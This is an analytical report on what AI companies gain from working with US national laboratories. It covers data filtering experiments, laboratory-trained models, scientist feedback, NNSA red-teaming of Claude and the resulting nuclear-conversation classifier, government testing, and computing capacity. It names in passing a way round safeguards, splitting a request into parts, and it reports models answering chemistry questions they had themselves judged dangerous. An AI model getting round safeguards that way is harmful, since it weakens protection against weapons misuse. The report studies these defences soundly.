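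If Brookhaven had kept the structures private and shared them only with DeepMind, Baidu could not have trained HelixFold. DeepMind might have had no competitors for a long time, since the collection took fifty years to build. Critics of Genesis fear that sort of advantage. But a private databank would probably have been much smaller, because scientists around the world contributed their structures to a collection they could all use.

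### Open Molecules 2025

A more recent example is Open Molecules 2025, a chemistry dataset that Meta and Berkeley Lab released in May 2025. It contains more than 140 million calculations on about 83 million molecular systems, some with as many as 350 atoms. The calculations took billions of processor core-hours, according to *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025).

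Each calculation starts from the positions of a molecule's atoms and uses density functional theory, a standard approximation for the behaviour of electrons, to work out the molecule's energy and the force on every atom. A model trained on the results learns to predict energies and forces directly, with a fraction of the computation. Chemists want such models for designing drugs and batteries, but a better general understanding of how molecules behave is also weapons-adjacent.

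Meta had a short head start. *UMA* (2025) explains that Meta trained its own chemistry models on about 75 million of the calculations before the full set was ready, and planned to retrain the versions it released on all of them. By October, *Platonic Transformers* (2025) was using the public data to train a different type of model. Meta did this work with a national laboratory without signing a Genesis memorandum, and in July 2026 it wrote that its models were powering the first Genesis projects.

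Training on narrow data can leave a model with unexpected weaknesses. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026), a review, describes two earlier models, trained mostly on the interiors of solids, that systematically underestimated energies and forces and had difficulty with surfaces. UMA was trained on half a billion structures of many kinds, and the version trained on every dataset outperformed one trained only on molecular crystals. A laboratory's archive on one class of material may therefore be most useful when added to a company's existing broad collection.

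If Meta had kept Open Molecules 2025 secret, a rich competitor could have recreated it by paying for the computing. A competitor with a comparable simulation program could recreate Livermore's copper and tantalum simulations the same way. But computing can't replace an experiment that nobody else is equipped or allowed to run.

### What models lose without the data

Experiments that remove specialist data from training give the best measurements of how much that data helps a model. Researchers usually run them to see whether leaving out hazardous material makes a model safer, but if the model loses an ability, the size of the loss also shows how much the data contributed.

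In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text. For another, they filtered out documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, about 8% of the main collection. Both models trained on about 550 billion tokens, so any difference between them came from the content of the training data rather than the amount.

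The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The original multiple-choice test can mislead, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a stricter version that didn't show the model the choices. On the stricter version, the filtered model did no better than chance. Its scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

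However, filtered models did well on a separate set of 1,000 questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A laboratory can therefore get much of the benefit of its archive by giving documents to an ordinary model, as Los Alamos does with its search tool.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of language models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. It did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

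That result required removing medical words and phrases wherever they appeared. Removing only whole medical documents had the same effect as cutting computing about thirtyfold, probably because models learn a surprising amount from fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for instance, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A company without access to a laboratory's archive may likewise learn some of its contents from papers and talks that mention the work in passing.

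Scientific foundation models show a similar loss. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compared protein models of five sizes trained with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, where a score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average score by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements, while scores on 186 sets of non-viral measurements stayed about the same.

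Increasing the model's size did not make up for the missing viral data. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the ordinary model gained 0.196 on viral proteins, while the model trained without viral data gained 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about the same amount. Most of the loss from leaving out viral data was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For other families, the differences were small or uncertain.

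Rathi and Radford also found that larger models lost more, so in both experiments scale alone didn't make up for a missing subject. But all of these models are small by current standards, and removing a whole field is a much bigger change than adding one archive to a model that has already read the field's literature. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. By the same logic, a single narrow archive might add much less than these experiments suggest.

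### Models trained at the national laboratories

Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether specialist data helps, in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*. The team, from Los Alamos and Nvidia, studied inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or another driver crushes a capsule of fuel until the fuel starts to fuse. The field shares some physics with thermonuclear weapons, and its data is scarce because experiments are rare.

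Prospero began as an open-weight model with 49 billion weights. Its developers trained it on about 1.3 million scientific documents chosen for their fusion vocabulary, then fine-tuned it on about a million questions with worked answers, some 180,000 of them about fusion.

Fusion researchers wrote 250 test questions, and two of the researchers checked each one. Each of 22 models answered every question three times, without internet access. Software checked the numbers and algebra, and three AI judges marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. An answer with a serious physics error could score no more than 40%.

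Prospero scored 10.7 percentage points higher than its base model and improved on every type of question. The best general models still scored highest, although they also made serious errors, especially in calculations. Being able to look up fusion literature helped a smaller model but made no statistically significant difference to a leading one. Radha and colleagues recommend checking what existing models can already do before spending much on specialisation. This advice is easier to believe because it goes against the commercial interest of Nvidia, which sells the chips for that kind of training.

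The experiment is weaker evidence about secret data, because Prospero's documents came from three public collections, including the department's own archive of technical reports. The leading models had probably been trained on much of the same material. Also, nobody gave a leading model the same training as Prospero, which a partner would want to do.

Prospero also shows how much work specialisation takes. Scientists reviewed 650 of the fusion questions meant for training, rewrote many and kept only 450. At one stage, extra training on fusion texts made the model worse at general science because the model left more questions unanswered, and the team corrected this with broader training.

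The three weapons laboratories have trained models on data that isn't public. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson et al., 2026) describes how they do this with a method called federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data, which never leaves the laboratory, and sends the new weights to a central server. The server combines the weights and sends the result back for another round of training.

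The laboratories first tried this with Meta's Llama models on public papers. They then moved the system to classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train models on proprietary data from all three sites. No measured improvement from that work appears to be public. The work makes it more likely that the nuclear test records Vox mentioned are being used to train the laboratories' own models.

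An unclassified project gives a rough idea of what pooling data can do. It used four of the department's supercomputers to jointly fine-tune a small Llama model on chemistry, with a different group of tasks at each site. Over eight rounds, the model's test loss, a measure of its errors, fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the shared model consistently beat every version trained at a single site. But the chemistry questions were public, so an outsider with enough computing power could have done the same.

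The Transformational AI Models Consortium, now called ModCon, should eventually provide better evidence. The Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026), a presentation from May, lists 16 early teams. Most work on subjects such as power grids and microchips, but a few are closer to weapons-adjacent science, including teams for nuclear power and biological systems. ModCon also plans a leaderboard that ranks AI models on scientific work. None of the teams appears to have published a comparison of a model with and without laboratory data, but most Genesis projects are only months old.

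In August 2026 the department announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model that Arcee AI, a small American company, is developing with laboratory scientists. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, the laboratories will supply reviewed scientific materials, choose realistic tasks and check the results. The model will train on reconstructions of real projects that include old code, conflicting logs and failed runs.

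Arcee will see this material before its competitors do and will learn how to train on it. But Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* says the weights and a technical report will be released, so competitors could soon use the model and build on it. Genesis-Science-1 would then be more like a shared resource, such as AlphaFold's public databank, than a private advantage. To find out whether the laboratories' material made a difference, somebody would need to train a second version without it.

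### Data that would add the most

The most valuable data for a model would be results that a company can't read about, calculate or pay someone else to measure. In biology, that probably means measurements that link a pathogen's genes to its behaviour. Genetic sequences are plentiful, but a sequence alone doesn't show how a virus behaves in a living animal. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of work by the US National Academies.

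In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) expect measurements of this kind to contribute most to dangerous abilities in models, because cells and organisms are too complicated to predict from genes alone. They acknowledge that this is partly an assumption. Several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if that approach keeps improving, the measurements will matter less.

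Records of failed experiments may be more useful to an AI company. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 ways to make an alloy and 90 of them crack. A journal article will describe the ten that worked, or perhaps only the best of those. A model trained on such articles will overestimate the next recipe's chance of working. The laboratory's notebooks also record the failures, so a model trained on them can better predict what is likely to go wrong. Many such records are unclassified, but a competitor without access to them would have to repeat the experiments to get the same data. Radha and colleagues suggest using failures and null results from fusion experiments in a similar way.

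Nuclear test records are probably the hardest data to replace. But even with many measurements from each of the 1,054 tests, they are a tiny dataset compared with 200,000 protein structures or 140 million molecular calculations, and a model would not learn much physics from them alone. Their value is in checking simulations. A model trained on simulations corrected against the records could be very good, but it would be as secret as the records.

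### Graded controls on pathogen data

Biology has nothing like Restricted Data, but some biologists want a limited version. In February 2026, Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. Their article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, builds on an appeal for data controls that more than 100 researchers had endorsed.

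The companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues sets out five levels:

| Level | Data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data, with no restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, persist or escape detection |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment |
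| 4 | Variants of possible pandemic viruses with enhanced versions of those traits |

The restrictions would apply to new data and tighten at each level. *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Pannu, puts the restricted share at about 1% of biological data. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would run their programs at a secure computing centre and take away only results that had passed a check. They could not export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Gil has described much the same rule for models trained on secrets.

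Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that the main concern is biological models trained on DNA, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT or Claude. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2, two biological models, had already left out data on some viruses, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite the models' poor results on those viruses as evidence that controlling data works. Pannu complained that developers have to guess what to leave out because they have no expert guidance.

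A new disease outbreak would be the hardest case for data access controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic blog post, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The Science proposal would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to decide in January, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread. Even a short delay might have slowed vaccines and tests.

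Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, who supports graded access, says it is still unclear whether the controls would need to cover only human pathogens or much more of biology. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that developers who want to keep a hazardous ability out of a model mostly have to exclude large amounts of data. Controls on new data can also do little about data already on the web.

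The proposal could also change who has an advantage. Most biological data is open today, so a partner gets little exclusive data from a national laboratory. If governments put the most informative measurements in a few secure centres, companies with access would know more than those without it, even if they had to leave their model weights behind. A fair system would have to admit qualified competitors on the same terms. Otherwise, a safety rule could give some companies a closed databank, which AlphaFold's developers never had.

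### Could better reasoning make the data unnecessary?

General models are improving so fast that the laboratories' data may not matter for long. By the time a laboratory has cleaned an archive and fine-tuned a model on it, a newer general model may do better without that data. Los Alamos, for example, built Prospero from a descendant of a 2024 Llama model, and newer general models beat it without any special training in fusion. The National Academies observed in 2025 that the most competitive AI systems start from enormous amounts of general data and specialise afterwards.

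Better reasoning would help with many of the errors that remain. On the Los Alamos test, a serious error meant something like a wrong unit or an incorrect equation. A physicist who makes such mistakes needs to be more careful and would get little help from another archive, and the same is probably true of a model.

But a model can't use reasoning to replace a measurement that nobody has published. A very good physicist could use theory to estimate the temperature at which a metal melts under extreme pressure, but would not know how far off the estimate was without experimental data. The removal experiments also count against the argument, since larger models lost more when a subject was missing. Smarter models may get more out of the same data, which would make the data more valuable.

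*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models can develop dangerous abilities from training data that a filter has approved. If they can, a competitor might gain some weapons-adjacent abilities without seeing a laboratory's records.

For now, reasoning seems likely to matter more than specialist data on questions that can be answered from known physics with enough computing, which include much of chemistry and materials science. Laboratory data should remain valuable for questions about plutonium, the behaviour of pathogens, and anything else that depends on experiments few people can do. An AI company that trained on such data would probably gain a narrow advantage on those questions and little in science generally.

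The laboratories could test whether specialist data improves a model without releasing secrets. They already have the computers, the data and at least one company's model weights. With the company's permission, they could fine-tune a current model on an unpublished archive, give both versions the same unclassified exam, and publish the two scores.

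## What companies learn from laboratory scientists

A scientist can help an AI company by trying a model on a hard problem and explaining what it got wrong, without handing over an archive. The companies write more openly about this than about any other part of their work with the national laboratories. The best-documented benefit so far is that Anthropic got better at spotting dangerous nuclear questions. There is little public evidence that laboratory scientists have made anyone's model better at science, although the rules of one large event allowed companies to use the scientists' feedback for that purpose. A competitor can buy most of this help elsewhere, but not the help that depends on nuclear secrets.

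### The AI Jam

On 28 February 2025, nine national laboratories held the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session". About 1,500 scientists explored more than 4,000 research questions in over 20,000 prompts, according to OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*. They used OpenAI's latest reasoning models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had launched that week. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says each researcher brought a difficult problem and recorded the prompts, the answers and how well the model did.

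The results were mixed. At Brookhaven, Paul Baity asked OpenAI's model to extend a program that simulates how vibrations and charges move through silicon. The model gave a new particle the wrong spin, then could not work out which files should use the particle. Baity had working code by the end of the day, but he told Plata and Yazak for *It's Time to Jam* that steering the model through such a task probably takes as much time as it saves. When his colleague Chuntian Cao tried an unsolved problem about how water scatters X-rays, the model explained the standard method correctly but got no further. Russell Bent at Los Alamos was happier, because the model wrote code for natural gas networks that he could put straight into his own program, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025).

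The companies were due to receive records of scientists' work with the models. Under the rules in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025), participants saved their prompts, the models' answers and their own analysis. Laboratory leaders then combined these records and removed anything sensitive, and the companies checked the sessions that used their models. The laboratories and the companies could use the remaining records for "model development, training, and model evaluation purposes".

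So the laboratories have agreed at least once to let AI companies train on their scientists' work, though Sandia prevented such training when it set up its own chatbot. Neither company appears to have said whether it trained on the work. OpenAI promised a follow-up report on the day's findings but doesn't seem to have published one. The rules may be part of the reason, since nobody could publicly link a result to a particular model unless every participating company agreed.

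The rules also allowed the laboratories to give the records to companies that joined later Jams, but to no other outsiders. Berkeley Lab expected later Jams to include more companies' models. A competitor could therefore catch up by taking part, if the laboratories held another Jam and invited it.

### How a correction reaches a model

A scientist's comment has no effect until somebody turns it into training or testing material. In the case of Baity's particle with the wrong spin, OpenAI could pair his prompt with the corrected file and fine-tune a model to imitate it. It could also show many scientists pairs of answers, record which ones they prefer, and train a second model to predict their preferences. The second model can score answers far faster than people can, and OpenAI can use its scores to train the main model.

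A particle's spin has a right value, so a short program could check it without asking anyone. That makes the problem suitable for reinforcement learning, which OpenAI (2024) used on a large scale to train its o1 models. The model attempts a problem many times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. In one common version of the method, the push that each attempt gives the model is

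push = the attempt's score − the average score of all attempts

The most useful training problems are ones that the model solves only sometimes, and experts who try a model on their own work are well placed to find them. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times, scoring 1 for each of its 4 right answers and 0 for each of its 12 wrong ones. The average score is 0.25, so training reinforces each right attempt with a weight of +0.75 and discourages each wrong one with a weight of −0.25. If the model always fails or always succeeds, every score equals the average and it learns nothing from the problem.

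A company can also keep a problem out of training and use it as a test, so that engineers can see where the model is weak and whether the next version is better. Oak Ridge expected the Jam to help the laboratories develop "benchmark challenge problems" of this sort.

Four thousand questions are very little compared with the text used to train a large model, but they could make a useful set of problems for reinforcement learning. However, many of them probably had no answer that a program could check. Cao's problem, for example, was unsolved, so nobody could have graded a complete answer to it.

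### What Los Alamos told OpenAI about o1

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, a group from Los Alamos was at a research meeting at the University of Michigan. The group set aside its agenda and asked almost 20 researchers to try the new model on problems they chose and to deliver results within a week. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) describes 16 of these problems.

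Most of the researchers rated the model's reasoning as equal to a master's or doctoral student's, but they found few of its ideas new. A project on the geometry of colour took two days instead of the expected two weeks. In a project on safety margins that prevent accidental nuclear chain reactions, the model's equations helped a researcher find a statistical justification for part of an existing method. But on a problem about stabilising an unpredictable system, the model made critical errors and kept producing arguments for them.

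Companies want to know about faults like these, but OpenAI's competitors could read about them too, because Los Alamos published the report. OpenAI may have learned more in person. Two weeks after the report came out, researchers from Livermore and Los Alamos visited the company to discuss reasoning models, and in December OpenAI staff toured Livermore's fusion laser.

### Ten beginners and some bacteria

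OpenAI's biology work with Los Alamos had started a few months earlier. OpenAI (2024) announced in July that it would study whether GPT-4o, a model that could process images and speak, helped experts and novices do harmless laboratory tasks. The tasks would stand in for more complicated ones that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

A smaller, different study came out 17 months later. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, each had to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Anyone who failed could try once more, and an expert briefly helped those who got stuck.

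| | Internet only | o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished every step at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished every step within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Had proinsulin in the final sample | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

These numbers are much too small to show that o1 helped. Only four people in total succeeded at the first attempt. If o1 made no difference, at least three of those four would be in the o1 group by chance about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and acknowledge that its results are not statistically significant. They also found the task too easy, since most people without AI eventually completed it. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) claimed more than the results support when it said the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills.

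The researchers' observations may have been more useful to OpenAI than the scores. In early trials they used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice. Volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 in text seemed to solve these problems, but o1's long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that companies could make misuse harder by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. OpenAI could also use the same observation to train a model on how the equipment really works, which would make the model more helpful to both honest and dishonest users.

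Los Alamos paid for the study from its internal research budget, and OpenAI provided access to its models and some technical help. In that sense the public financed a test of a company's product. But the paper is free to read, and by the time it appeared, OpenAI had been selling o1 for a year. Romero-Severson and colleagues concede that such experiments take too long to repeat for every new model.

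### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude (trying to get dangerous answers out of it) in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a nuclear weapon, written so that the company could legally receive it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

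Anthropic and the Department of Energy tested their tool for spotting dangerous nuclear chats on hundreds of artificial prompts. According to Anthropic, it caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that the other 5.2% of harmful prompts got through.

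The perfect score on harmless prompts is only limited evidence that the classifier rarely flags harmless conversations. Anthropic's percentages imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. A 1% error rate would matter in practice because almost all real conversations are harmless. Among a million conversations that included 100 dangerous ones, such a classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

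Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had got people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing that it was switched on.

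Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, but it is unclear whether any other company has built a classifier from NNSA's list. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) on nuclear security covers civilian nuclear materials and facilities, a related but different problem.

### Testing arranged by the government

A small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, now arranges much of the government's testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST is separate from the Department of Energy's laboratories.

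Five large companies are known to have testing agreements with the centre. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supply a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do.

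National laboratories contribute through a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST listed the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories among the first members. The companies' agreements allow for testing in classified settings, and NIST expects them to lead to "voluntary product improvements". Weapons scientists could therefore influence a company's model without the company seeing their test questions.

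How often this happens is not public. NIST has not said how many of the 40 evaluations dealt with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or which companies' models went through classified tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes the centre's job as leading unclassified evaluations, so other agencies may do most of the classified work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a June 2026 executive order set up another classified test, but the test covers only the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the National Security Agency sets the standard. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models that August and had still not released it in September.

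In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first test to come out of its partnership with the centre. Scale built it under a CRADA, and the centre chose the subject, chemistry. The test has 600 expert-written questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

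Scale keeps the questions private so that companies cannot train on them. A company can learn that its model is weak at planning a synthesis, for example, without getting 600 worked examples to correct the weakness. Because Scale tested so many models, the results also give no single partner an advantage. Scale may gain the most, because it now knows what the government wants from such a test and hopes to build more of them.

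### Does safer also mean more able?

Learning what to refuse is different from learning more science. NNSA's list helps Anthropic recognise a suspicious conversation, but a company can recognise a question about a weapon without knowing the answer. The classifier runs separately from Claude and doesn't change Claude's weights. Guerra and Khlaaf worry that AI companies lack the expertise to decide what is secret, but here NNSA decided that before it shared anything.

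Some tests come closer to teaching the company weapons-related science. To find out whether a model could help a weapons programme, an expert has to write hard questions and know the right answers, and a company that received both could train its model on them. Even a list of which answers were wrong would be useful to the company. A careful government tester will therefore share only a general finding, such as that the model's safeguards fail when a user splits a request into parts. The company can fix that without its model learning any physics or biology.

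Better refusals can still make a model more useful to scientists. Anthropic notes that an overcautious model might refuse to help with nuclear engineering coursework. A company that can distinguish dangerous questions from similar but harmless ones can let its model answer more of the harmless ones, which helps engineers without any added scientific knowledge in the model. Refusals in chemistry seem to have plenty of room for improvement. Scale expected models to refuse questions with high risks and few benefits and to answer those with low risks and large benefits, but it found no such pattern. The models answered most of the questions that they themselves had identified as potentially dangerous.

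Safety testing might also let a company release a stronger model sooner. In 2024, OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under a rule like that, a company with reliable safeguards could release its model a few weeks or months before a competitor whose model was equally capable but whose safeguards weren't ready. That lead would be commercially valuable, but it isn't the kind of advantage that critics of the partnerships fear, because the competitor's model is just as good at science and will go on sale as soon as its safeguards are ready.

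No published case shows that a national laboratory's testing led a company to release a model earlier. The Los Alamos biology study could not have sped up the release of o1, because OpenAI released it long before the results came out. Testing can also reveal a danger and delay a release, so a company that works with the laboratories may sometimes release models later than one that doesn't.

### What a competitor can buy

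OpenAI's own practice shows how much of this expertise is available outside the laboratories, where any competitor could also hire it. The US and UK AI safety institutes both tested o1 before its release, but OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) leaves out their results and relies on experts the company found itself. For nuclear and radiological questions, OpenAI brought in nine specialists with experience in industry and government. For chemistry and biology, it hired a contractor, Signature Science. OpenAI reports that the contractor's experts worked through 34 scenarios with a version of o1 that had no safeguards, and rated the risk as medium in 22 and low in 12.

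Expertise in biology is especially easy to find outside the national laboratories, since most of it was never secret. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, writes its own tests of virology and laboratory technique and has run them on an unreleased model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio found that novices with access to AI models outperformed those without it on seven of eight sets of questions. This is stronger evidence than the Los Alamos pilot offers, although the tasks were all done on a computer and so did not test hands-on laboratory skill.

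A company without a government partner can also get results from real biology experiments, as long as it can pay for them and the work is legal. OpenAI reports that it worked with the start-up Red Queen Bio to test how well GPT-5 could improve a standard cloning procedure. It also connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the robots carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. OpenAI repeated this six times.

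AI companies seldom publish what they pay experts, but the AI Jam allows a rough estimate of the cost. A competitor that hired 1,500 specialists for an eight-hour day at $150 an hour would spend $1.8 million, which any leading AI company could afford. It would struggle to find that many good physicists free on the same day, but it could spread the work over a year.

OpenAI also gets access to laboratory scientists, mostly in exchange for its own products. In July 2026 it pledged $4 million worth of Codex, its coding agent, to about 2,000 researchers on the Genesis Mission, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026). It also promised to give trusted laboratory leaders early access to some models so they could prepare evaluations and other groundwork, and to provide $3 million in computing credit for two large projects. One will map which scientific problems AI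 can already help solve and which still need new experiments. The map would be useful to a company deciding what to work on next, though OpenAI intends it to help researchers and governments too.

Competitors can make similar offers, and Anthropic and Google already have. Some of the laboratories' own tests should also be open to everyone, because the Department of Energy says the Genesis team in charge of AI models is creating open benchmarks.

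Nuclear weapons expertise is much harder to buy. A competitor can hire a retired Los Alamos physicist to write questions about shock waves that may be as good as a current employee's, but that physicist would need the government's approval to produce a list like NNSA's. Only NNSA and the Department of Energy can decide which lessons from secret work are safe to share, so a company they refuse to work with cannot get those lessons legally. So far, though, the only such lessons known to have reached a product help it recognise dangerous conversations, and Anthropic has offered to share what it did with them.

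Experts' comments on written answers may also be becoming less useful as models improve. In SecureBio's tests, the unreleased model outperformed every expert in one comparison. A virologist who would have got the question wrong can do little to correct the model's answer, but can still run an experiment and report the result. If companies come to need experimental results more than graded answers, they will have more reason to work with laboratories whose instruments exist nowhere else.

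## Does government computing power add to what companies own?

The national laboratories have instruments that exist nowhere else, but their AI computers are much smaller than those of the companies they work with. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's computers could have done in about three hours the training that would take Venado 90 days. Government machines are therefore unlikely to help the largest AI companies build better models. They are more useful to a start-up that designs materials, because it owns few computers and has more use for the scientific simulations that government machines run well.

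### Ninety days on Venado

There is no public sign that OpenAI trained anything on Venado. But suppose Los Alamos had lent the company the whole machine for the roughly 90 days between o3's arrival and the laboratory's announcement.

Vox puts Venado's speed at around 10 exaflops, or 10 billion billion calculations a second. This is a peak speed, and Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer* reports that it applies to FP8, a format that stores each number in only 8 bits. Training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If this one reached 40% of the peak, which would be respectable, then over 7.8 million seconds Venado would supply

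10¹⁹ × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations

The real figure is probably about half that. Vox counts 3,480 Nvidia "superchips" in Venado, but according to NNSA only 2,560 include a GPU, the type of chip that does nearly all the calculations in AI training. The other 920 are ordinary processors. Each GPU is rated at about 2 petaflops (2 million billion calculations a second) with 8-bit numbers (FP8), so together they reach about 5 exaflops. Chipmakers often quote double the usable speed by assuming that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. That doubling would explain the 10 exaflops, but the assumption rarely holds in training. On this basis, Venado could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁵ calculations in 90 days. A company that trained with 16-bit numbers, as many do for at least part of the work, would get fewer.

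The largest training run of known size was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Venado would need nearly eight years to do that many. Grok 4 dates from 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so the best models of late 2026 probably took more.

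### Counting in H100s

Epoch AI measures a computer's power by the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match its top speed on 8-bit numbers. Venado's GPUs are similar to the H100, and the whole machine equals about 2,600 of them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI in December 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It also puts Google DeepMind and Anthropic above a million. These totals cover research, training and answering customers' questions, so a company could not devote all of its computing power to one model.

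| Computer | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,600 |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | 10,000 |
| Equinox, Argonne (planned) | 25,000 |
| Solstice, Argonne (planned) | 250,000 |
| Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest data centre | 1.1 million |
| All computers used by OpenAI, December 2025 | 1.7 million |

The government figures in the table are calculated from the chips' rated speeds, and those for Argonne are the roughest. Nvidia advertises up to 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together, a number that HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* says "deserves a little decoding". That is 20 petaflops per chip, the rating for 4-bit numbers when the chip skips zeros. Each chip runs at about a quarter of that speed on 8-bit numbers without skipping zeros.

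*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private AI supercomputers had outpaced those in government and universities. The gap is likely to grow. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, while a national laboratory can wait years for a new machine.

### Lux and Discovery

The Department of Energy announced two supercomputers for Oak Ridge in October 2025, both using AMD chips. Lux is already running. Discovery is due in 2028 and should be much faster than Frontier, the laboratory's current flagship. AMD puts the public and private investment in the two machines at $1 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or $1 billion every nine or ten days.

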